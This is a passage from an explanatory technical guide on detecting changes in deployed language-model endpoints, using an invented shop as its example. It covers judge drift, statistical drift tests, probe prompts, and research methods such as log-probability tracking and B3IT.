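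Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this on two sets of human-rated texts. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised coherence scores by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter prompt lowered them by 0.09 to 0.13, or about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new outputs, the method detected the model change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in 7% of runs. These runs combined several quality scores, and coherence changed less than most of them, so monitoring coherence alone would probably require more anchors.

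An average can miss the worst kind of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new judges score the same research proposals, and distinguish three effects:

- The whole scale moves. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on a larger set. The shop can correct for this by calibrating the new scores on its anchors.
- The order changes. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula can convert the old scores, so the shop has to rescore stored replies.
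- The judge stops distinguishing. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each. The shop should not use such a judge.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on anchors can identify which effect has occurred, and they treat it as a warning sign if more than half the scores are identical. Most of the shop's replies deserve a 5, so this rule would give a false warning on a random sample. The anchors therefore need to include many replies that loop, contradict themselves or are unfinished.

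Before the provider withdraws a judge, the shop should run the old and new judges on the same replies for a week or two and mark the switch on the chart. It should do the same when it edits the judge's prompt.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people as the traffic changes, for instance when customers start asking about a new product. Old anchors cannot reveal this, so staff have to grade some recent replies every month and compare their grades with the judge's scores.

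### Cost and sampling

Li used about 600 input and 30 output tokens per judge call and paid 0.0195 cents for a cheap judge and 0.156 cents for a strong one. The other rows below assume 1 millisecond per reply for the counting checks and 20 milliseconds for a small model, on a graphics processor that costs 2 dollars an hour:

| Check | Cost per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Script, repetition and punctuation | About 6 cents |
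| Perplexity or embedding model | About $1 each |
| Entailment model, three pairs per reply | About $3 |
| Cheap LLM judge | $19.50 |
| Strong LLM judge | $156 |
| Strong LLM judge, 20 calls per reply | $3,120 |

Running a strong judge on every reply would cost the shop about 57,000 dollars a year, and more if conversations were longer or the judge reasoned before answering.

A random sample is enough to track the average score. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 2,000 random replies has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √2,000, or about 0.02, so a fall of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Scoring 2,000 replies a day costs about 3 dollars, and rescoring 200 anchors daily adds 31 cents.

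A random sample includes too few replies to small groups of customers. If 1% of customers write in Spanish, only about 20 of the 2,000 sampled replies will be in Spanish. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while a monitor that tracked topics separately did. The shop could add 300 Spanish replies a day to the sample for less than 50 cents, and weight the results so that the extra replies don't distort the overall average.

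Sampling cannot stop individual bad replies, so the shop should run the script, repetition and punctuation checks on every reply, and could send flagged replies to the judge. The judge's scores for replies sent this way must stay out of the random sample's average. Otherwise, a stricter repetition threshold would change the average even if the assistant's replies stayed the same.

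## Testing live outputs for a shift over time

Every other validator can produce a daily series like the coherence average. Each result in the log has a time, so the invented shop can count how many responses a validator checked each day and how many failed. It should store both counts, because a failure rate of 0.5% is a less precise estimate when it comes from 5,000 responses than from 100,000. For scores and lengths, it should keep the individual values or a histogram, since an average can stay the same while the extremes grow. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats such a series as a summary of a much more complicated stream of prompts, responses and feedback. Statisticians already have methods for finding changes in a series of numbers.

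The basic tool is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution.

### Choosing the windows

The reference window is the period the shop treats as normal, and the current window is the period it wants to check. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* gives the example of a monitor that runs on 31 January, using the last seven days as the current window and the 24 days before them as the reference. The windows should not overlap, because shared data would make them look more alike. Whole weeks suit the shop because its customers probably ask different things at weekends. If the shop can't wait a week, it can compare today with the same weekday in the past month.

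The reference can be fixed or move forward with time. Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics*, a monitoring vendor's guide, offers both options, with a fixed dataset for long-term drift and the last 30 days for short-term anomalies. A moving reference can miss slow changes. Suppose format failures rise by 0.01 percentage points a week. Even with 700,000 responses a week, chance could easily explain each weekly increase, yet the rate would go from 0.40% to 0.92% in a year. Comparing each week with the first would probably reveal the rise within about three weeks.

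A fixed reference has the opposite fault. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated AI agents exchanging answers while some of the facts changed. A fixed reference kept raising alarms as the agents learned the new facts, while a moving one largely avoided this. The researchers then made one agent start giving bad answers. The moving reference detected the change when it took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the results mostly stayed within the limits while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell. The shop can run both kinds of comparison and restart the fixed one when it changes the assistant on purpose.

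### A test for each kind of data

| Data | Example from the shop | Suitable test or distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Format failures | Two-proportion test |
| Categories | The `action` field | Chi-square test |
| Numbers | Reply length, toxicity score | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
| Categories or grouped numbers | Either of the above | Population stability index, Jensen-Shannon divergence |
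| Embeddings | The meaning of replies | Kernel or energy test |

**Pass rates.** Suppose the share of responses that fail the format check at the first attempt rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. The two-proportion test divides the change by its standard error, the typical size of a change due to chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two windows, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses, and p is the failure rate across both windows combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, which means chance alone would produce a gap that large in at most 5% of comparisons.

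With 100,000 responses a day, failures rise from 400 to 500 and z is about 3.3. With 5,000 responses a day, the same proportional rise is from 20 to 25 failures, and z is only about 0.75. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, the smaller deployment would need about 70,000 responses in each window, or two weeks of traffic.

The formula assumes responses are independent, but as Xie points out, earlier answers affect what users ask next. If failures came in groups of four because customers with long orders kept retrying, the standard error would double and z would fall from 3.3 to about 1.7. The shop can reduce this problem by counting conversations with at least one failure instead of individual failed responses.

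**Categories.** The chi-square test compares each count with the count expected if the proportions had not changed:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

These are invented counts for two days:

| Action | Yesterday | Today | Expected on each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | 93,000 | 92,700 | 92,850 |
| `refund` | 4,000 | 4,100 | 4,050 |
| `escalate` | 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,100 |

The chi-squared statistic, summed over all six observed counts, is 8.2. With three categories and two days, any value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. Escalations contribute 6.5 of the 8.2, so staff should look at those first.

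The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares scores or lengths from two time windows by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 60% of yesterday's replies had at most 50 words and 57% of today's do, the gap at that point is 0.03. With n values in each window, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.06 for 1,000 replies and 0.006 for 100,000.

This test is weak at the extremes of a distribution, according to the documentation of DataEval, a software library for checking data. Suppose the number of endless replies rises from 10 a day to 310. This moves the cumulative distribution by at most 0.003, half the critical value, so the test would probably miss the change. A two-proportion test on the share of replies over 500 words would detect it, with a z of about 17.

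**Distances.** The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people a credit model was built on. It compares the share of outputs in each group:

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a group's share in the current window and q is its share in the reference. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means a very slight change and a PSI above 0.2 means a significant one. This rule can be badly wrong for the shop. If refunds rise from 4% to 9% of responses and escalations stay at 3%, the PSI is only 0.04, although the shop is now paying 5,000 more refunds a day. Refunds would have to reach about 12% before the PSI passed 0.1.

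In small samples, by contrast, the index can be high even if nothing has changed, averaging around 0.2 with 100 replies in each window and ten groups. It is also undefined if a group is empty in one window.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this last problem by comparing each window with the average of the two. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance for the refunds is 0.09.

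**Embeddings.** An energy test compares distances between the vectors of individual replies:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between windows − average distance within the reference − average distance within the current window

If the three averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.60, the result is 0.06. To find out whether chance could explain this, the shop mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If 10 of the random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is about 1%. A kernel test works in much the same way but measures similarity instead of distance. Two windows of 100,000 replies would require 10 billion comparisons between them, so the shop should take a sample of, say, 2,000 from each.

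*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which counts the reference texts whose nearest neighbour is another reference text. If the reference and live samples are the same size, this should be about half of the reference texts when nothing has changed, and more when the two sets have moved apart. The method was competitive with kernel tests in the paper's experiments, but these tested for machine-written text and hallucinations rather than changes at an endpoint.

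These embedding tests don't show what changed. DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* suggests training a classifier to tell the two windows apart and examining which features it relies on. The shop could also read the replies that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

### Significant changes that do not matter

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Suppose reply lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words, and replies become half a word longer on average. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is only about 0.01, but with 100,000 replies a day, the p-value is about 0.0001. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if nothing had changed, not how large the change is. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore calculates an effect size separately from the p-value.

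*Which test is the best?* (2022), from the monitoring software company Evidently AI, shows that the methods differ widely in sensitivity. The company's team artificially raised the values of three numerical variables. With more than 100,000 observations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged a rise of 0.5%. With 100,000, PSI reacted only to rises above 10%. When the team changed only a fifth of the data, PSI and the Jensen-Shannon distance barely reacted even to large changes.

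Evidently AI suggests sampling a large dataset before running the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This reduces the number of alarms, but it makes the smallest detectable change depend on the sample size rather than on what the shop cares about. It seems better to keep all the data and decide in advance on the smallest change that matters. The shop might choose 0.1 percentage points for format failures, 0.5 points for refunds and five words for average length. It then investigates only changes that are statistically significant and at least this large.

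Wasserstein distance makes such a limit easy to set for lengths. It is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the shop can express it as a number of words. In NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide to open-source monitoring software, this distance grew in proportion to a shift in the average.

A confidence interval gives the size of a change and its uncertainty. For the rise in format failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points, or roughly 40 to 160 extra failures a day. For the smaller shop, whose test was not significant, the interval runs from a fall of 0.16 points to a rise of 0.36, which would nearly double its failure rate.

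The statistical literature offers no universal limit for an acceptable shift. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are questionable with large samples. They propose effect sizes for credit scoring, but a bank or a shop still has to decide how large an effect is worth acting on.

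### The cost of testing every day

If the shop tests 20 independent metrics every day at the 5% level, it will get an average of one false alarm a day even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one on any day is 64%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will soon start ignoring the alerts.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Each metric is then tested at the 0.25% level, which requires a z of about 3.02, and the shop gets a false alarm about once every 20 days. The rise in format failures, with a z of 3.3, would still be significant. However, smaller real changes take longer to detect.

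A control chart uses the variation measured in past data instead of a theoretical standard error. Helm and colleagues use the standard version, which raises an alarm when a value is more than k standard deviations from the reference average. Suppose the daily format failure rate averaged 0.40% over the past four weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. With k set to 3, the limits are 0.31% and 0.49%, so a day at 0.50% triggers an alarm. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.02 points, so the two-proportion test would treat some ordinary variation as a shift. If the daily values follow a bell curve, 20 charts with these limits together give about one false alarm every two and a half weeks.

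Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also causes false alarms. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated runs of 200 fair coin tosses and tested for bias at the 5% significance level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks the data, gave a false alarm in 3.1%.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains such tests as a form of betting. For the shop, the bet could work like this:

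1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each response, multiply the stake by how much likelier the result is at a failure rate of 0.5% than at 0.4%. A failure multiplies it by 1.25 and a pass by about 0.999.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% level.

If the true rate stays at 0.4%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if the shop checks after every response. If the rate is 0.5% from the start, reaching 20 takes about 26,000 responses, or six hours.

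The bet works badly if the change comes later, because the stake shrinks towards zero while the rate is normal. Change-point methods solve this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor will then eventually raise a false alarm, so the shop has to choose how often it will accept one. With a threshold of 3 million instead of 20, false alarms come at least 30 days apart on average, and the rise to 0.5% takes about 1.3 days to detect. Xie describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central one in online monitoring. These figures assume independent responses and a known normal rate, so real monitors need thresholds tested on past data.

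### Changes in what customers ask

A real shift in outputs does not mean that the model has changed. Suppose the assistant fails the format check on 0.2% of questions about single items and 2.2% of questions about orders with several items. The failure rate could rise from 0.4% to 0.5% in two ways:

| Request type | Last week, daily | More long orders | Model worse on long orders |
|---|---|---|---|
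| Single item | 180 of 90,000 | 170 of 85,000 | 180 of 90,000 |
| Several items | 220 of 10,000 | 330 of 15,000 | 320 of 10,000 |
| Total | 400 of 100,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 500 of 100,000 |

In the middle column the model performs as before, but customers ask about more long orders, perhaps before Christmas. In the last column the questions are the same, but the failure rate on long orders has risen from 2.2% to 3.2%. Testing each request type separately distinguishes the two cases, which the totals cannot do. It is also more sensitive, giving a z of about 4.4 for long orders in the last column, compared with 3.3 for the total.

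The shop can track one overall figure by applying last week's mix of requests to today's failure rates. In the middle case this gives 90% × 0.2% + 10% × 2.2% = 0.4%, so the change in the mix explains the whole rise.

The shop has to sort requests by the customer's message or order, not by the assistant's response. If it sorted by `action`, a model that started refunding too readily would shift its responses into a different group. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes grouping requests by meaning when data are scarce, then comparing each group with the previous period or a fixed baseline. This treats all requests in a group as equivalent, so if the questions within a group get harder, the model can still appear to have got worse. Naveed and colleagues found that comparisons by subgroup receive less attention than checks on overall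 figures.

Real users' prompts change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared the prompts using MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that approaches 1 when two sets of text are alike. Random samples from the whole period scored 0.96 on average against each other, while earlier prompts scored 0.54 against later ones. In the pairs the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more instructions about format.

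The measured size of a shift did not reliably predict its effect. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts like those in the test. The first models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the test prompts came from a later period, but lost 87% and won about 2% when the prompts came from a different group of users. Yet MAUVE rated the user groups as slightly more alike than the periods.

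A shift can also have causes outside the model. Xie lists changes to a system's retrieved documents, tools and refusal policy. Retraining the toxicity classifier can also shift its scores. The shop sends a fixed set of prompts, called probe prompts, at intervals to rule out changes in what customers ask as the cause.

### General text drift and safety in DriftGuard

A shift in safety can be too small to show in the text as a whole. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested this on a toxicity classifier for user comments. They compared new comments with a reference set using five families of monitors:

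- General text drift is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the frequencies of short character sequences.
- Identity-harm drift is the change in the rate and average score of attacks on people's identity.
- Uncertainty drift is the change in the classifier's average entropy, which is highest when it gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic.
- Toxic-risk drift is the change in the average toxicity score and in the share of comments flagged.
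- False-negative-risk drift is the change in missed toxic comments as a share of all comments.

The system reacts if any monitor passes its threshold. One test compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments, and the other compared Jigsaw's comments with DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers. These are the main results, with values that passed the threshold in bold:

| Monitor | Needs labels | Threshold | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
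|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text drift | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.033** | Not available |
| Uncertainty | No | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Missed toxic comments | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

The general text drift monitor did not trigger in either test. Character frequencies depend mostly on topic and style, so a modest increase in identity attacks hardly affects them. The DynaHate result is less convincing because a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.30 would have caught that shift. Xin and colleagues describe the thresholds as choices for their experiment, not universal values. Both tests used data that the researchers expected to differ, so neither test measured how often the monitors would raise a false alarm on stable traffic.

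On Civil Comments, only the monitors that used human labels triggered. The classifier's own scores and uncertainty barely changed, so a live system without labels would have missed the shift. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for labels, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they did not test these in a live system.

About half the comments in the Civil Comments test were toxic, based on the reported recall and missed comments. The shop's random sample contained two toxic replies in 5,002, or 0.04%. Even if its classifier missed every toxic reply, missed replies would make up 0.04% of the total, far below DriftGuard's threshold of 0.5 percentage points. The shop would do better to track the miss rate among newly collected toxic replies, such as those customers complain about.

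## Testing the model with a fixed set of prompts

If the invented shop sends the endpoint the same probe prompts at intervals, it can tell a change in its assistant from a change in what customers ask. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model, the servers it runs on or the shop's own software.

One probe could be the complaint about the cracked teapot, sent from a test account with payments switched off. The rest of the request also has to stay the same every time the probe is sent, including the assistant's instructions, the test order and settings such as temperature. If the application adds today's date to each prompt, the test order will eventually pass the 14-day returns limit and the assistant will rightly stop offering a refund, so the shop should send a fixed date with its probes.

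### The GPT-4 code that stopped running

The best-known comparison of this kind dates from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task had 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers passed each output unchanged to LeetCode's automatic judge. They then repeated the test with any extra text removed. These are the shares of outputs that ran and passed:

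| Version | Output as written | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in Markdown code marks, so the judge could not run it. Software that used the raw output would have broken, although the code itself was no worse. The code may even have improved, since the number of problems solved rose from 26 to 35, but with only 50 problems that rise could be chance.

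Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then use cheaper training, called fine-tuning, to adjust how it responds, and they repeat this regularly. After such an update, a user may need a different prompt to get the same quality of answer.

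Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. All 500 numbers in the paper's first version were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 answered "prime" almost every time, while the June version almost always answered "not prime".

A later version of the paper uses 500 numbers of each kind, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes, most of which have a small factor. The March version could apparently identify these easier non-primes.

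The shop could make the same mistake with its probes. If every probe is a complaint that deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everyone will get a perfect score, so the set also needs complaints that don't deserve one.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in a model's behaviour are a serious problem for products, because developers work hard to find prompts that suit one version of it.

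### Why the same prompt gets different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 a set of opinion-survey questions twice each. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, so random variation explains only a small part of that change.

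**Sampling** is the deliberate cause. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which the temperature setting adjusts:

probability at temperature T = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

If "refund" has a probability of 70% at temperature 1 and "escalate" has 30%, their probabilities at temperature 0.5 are 84% and 16%. At temperature 0, the software always picks "refund".

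**Batching** can change a model's reply to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. If two tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

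**Hardware** has a similar effect, because two requests may go to different processors or software versions that round differently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around their averages throughout.

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an answer differed from the stored one would therefore raise many false alarms. The shop has to send each probe several times and test whether the answers have changed by more than they normally vary.

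### The permutation test step by step

Suppose the shop sent the teapot probe five times last week and five times this week. The replies had these numbers of words, invented like the shop:

- Last week: 41, 44, 45, 47, 48
- This week: 46, 52, 53, 54, 55

The shuffling that gives the energy test its p-value is called a permutation test, and it works with any measure of difference. For these reply lengths, the steps are:

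1. Choose a measure of difference and calculate it. Here it is the gap between the averages, which are 45 and 52, so the gap is 7.
2. Put all ten values in one pool. If nothing has changed, it is an accident which values came from which week.
3. Split the pool into two new groups of five and calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat this for every possible split, or for a thousand or more random ones if there are too many. Ten values give 252 splits.
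5. Find the share of splits with a gap of at least 7. There are six, so the p-value is 6 ÷ 252, or 2.4%.

At the 5% level, the shop would conclude that the length of these replies has changed. The test does not assume that the distribution has a particular shape.

With only three replies a week, there would be 20 splits. Two of them, the real split and its mirror image, always count toward the p-value, so it could never fall below 10%. The shop needs at least four replies in each group, and more to detect small changes.

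With several probes, the shop can add up their distances and test the total. It has to shuffle each probe's replies separately, because replies about teapots differ from replies about delivery times even if the model hasn't changed. It should also send the probes at the same hours each week. If last week's ran at night and this week's at noon, a difference in server load could produce a small p-value.

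### Methods that compare the text of replies

The simplest method needs only ordinary replies and their word counts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features of the texts with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Word count was among the best features for telling the models apart.

They also mixed texts from two models to imitate a partial change. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count detected a 3% change in the mix in 97% of comparisons, but it never detected a 2% change. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2% change 84% of the time.

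These samples are large for a routine check. The newer model's 22,000 texts came to about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost roughly $75 at $12 per million. The method makes more sense for a complete change of model, where smaller samples should be enough.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs far fewer replies because it compares their wording. The test used 25 prompts, sent about ten times each, and counted the positions at which two replies had the same token. If replies from the same period match each other more closely than replies from different periods, the model has probably changed.

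They tried this on open models with watermarked output or with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test's median power, the share of real changes it detected, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was mild quantisation.

If the model is open, the shop could also compare its provider's outputs with those of the published original. Gao and colleagues did this for 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave outputs detectably different from the original's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

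Stability Monitor takes more samples but keeps each reply to a few tokens. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how it makes 800 short requests to build a "fingerprint" of an endpoint. It converts the replies to embeddings, adds up the energy distances for all prompts and runs a permutation test against a baseline fingerprint. It then combines the results of successive fingerprints in a sequential test. After a change, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

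In a controlled trial with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected four kinds of change at the first opportunity: a different model family, a newer version, different server software and quantisation. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the paper gives only one example of each kind of change, which provides little evidence of how often the monitor would miss one.

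The newest method asks models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed it for customers who reach a model through a reseller and want to know whether they are getting the one they pay for. For each of five probes, the method uses a chi-square test to compare the counts from 50 new answers with those from 1,000 reference answers.

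One study tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models in its cost analysis, the method correctly determined whether the endpoint was serving the right model more than 99.5% of the time. But the tests replaced whole models, which is easier to detect than a small update to the same model.

### Methods that look at a single token

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the chosen token. These are much more informative than the token alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "refund" from 50% to 48%. A monitor that records only the chosen word would need about 10,000 replies from each period to detect this reliably. But the log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.73, and if it normally fluctuates by only 0.01, a handful of requests is enough to detect the change.

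Log-probability tracking sends "x", asks for one token of output and repeats this, for example ten times in each period. It averages each candidate token's log probability and calculates:

difference = average over tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To compare log-probability tracking with other methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, removed parts of others and added random noise to the rest. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and Model Equality Testing reached 0.670.

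The low figure for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its earlier results, because many of these alterations were far smaller than quantisation, and some were a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They could not confirm the changes because two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. Their threshold was strict, though, requiring a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

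The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only its output tokens. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a small update to the model won't change it. A border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny update can break the tie. B3IT finds these prompts by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that give different answers.

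The method sends each border input 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check sends five of these inputs three times each. If the model's output for an input is still split evenly between two tokens, the three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks, so using several inputs prevents many false alarms.

In tests on small open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, close to that of log-probability tracking. Over 23 days of monitoring, it detected persistent changes in eight of 53 commercial endpoints. One change matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer one twice the size. Border inputs exist for most endpoints but not all. The method also fails on models that reason before they answer if the provider hides the reasoning, because the first token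 is then not visible.

### Sensitivity and cost

The methods need very different numbers of requests:

| Method | What it observes | Requests per check | Reported sensitivity | Hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on text features | Word count, sentiment and others | Thousands | 3% change in the mix, with 11,000 texts per sample | Not reported |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of replies | 250 | AUC 0.670 | $146 |
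| Stability Monitor | Embeddings of short replies | 800 | Four of five changes at the first check | Not reported |
| Choices from short lists | Counts of each choice | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on four models, whole-model replacement only | About $26 to $420 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 10 | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | One token at temperature 0 | 15 | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 |

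The AUC figure in the last row comes from a larger set of models than the other two. The costs for the short-list method are for one audit every hour for a year, at 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

Log-probability tracking at $0.14 a year is about a thousand times cheaper than the $146 method, but neither sum covers a full check every hour. Judging by the token counts in the paper, $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours, and $146 pays for one reply an hour to each of the 25 prompts. B3IT's $2.20 covers a full check every hour. Log-probability tracking with ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the shop has little reason to choose between these two methods on price. It should use log probabilities if its endpoint returns them and B3IT if it doesn't.

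### What to do after a detection

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether customers will notice. When Stability Monitor flagged one provider in December 2025, the provider confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every new fingerprint of the same model triggered an alarm. Leshin and colleagues warn that constant variation in the servers can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

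A change in settings can also make the test reject an endpoint. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added a neutral instruction or changed the temperature slightly. For some models, even these minor changes often caused rejections. With larger changes, such as asking the model to prefer the last option, the test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time.

The direction of a change can mislead as well. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write book reviews, then added a line that told it to be "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but also to ignore that instruction. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line about being the brightest and happiest also lowered it, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but nobody could have inferred the instruction from the sentiment scores.

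A larger statistical distance does not necessarily mean worse answers either. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but similarly inaccurate because they failed in different ways.

The shop should therefore treat a detection as a reason to run task tests, which check answers against known correct ones. It first repeats the probes and checks whether its own staff have released anything, then reruns the prompts it uses before each release.

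Suppose it has 2,000 of these. The assistant used to get 1,900 right and now gets 1,880 right. A two-proportion test gives a z of only 1.4, which is not significant. But the prompts are the same in both runs, so the shop can look at the individual answers that changed. Sixty went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Random variation should move answers in both directions about equally, so the test is:

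z = (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.0

This is just significant at the 5% level. Staff should read the 60 new errors whether or not the result is significant, because a small change in the average can hide many changes in individual answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points between versions, but 12% of its answers changed.

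The task tests should record format failures separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a formatting change like GPT-4's code marks could look like a loss of ability. The shop also has to save the model's earlier answers, since it may not be able to query the old version after a change.

If the task tests show no harm, the shop keeps the new version and collects a new baseline. B3IT may then need new border inputs, because the update has probably broken the old ties.

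### Changes that probes can miss

If a probe monitor raises no alerts, that is good evidence that the whole endpoint has not switched to a different model, but much weaker evidence against faults that affect only some requests.

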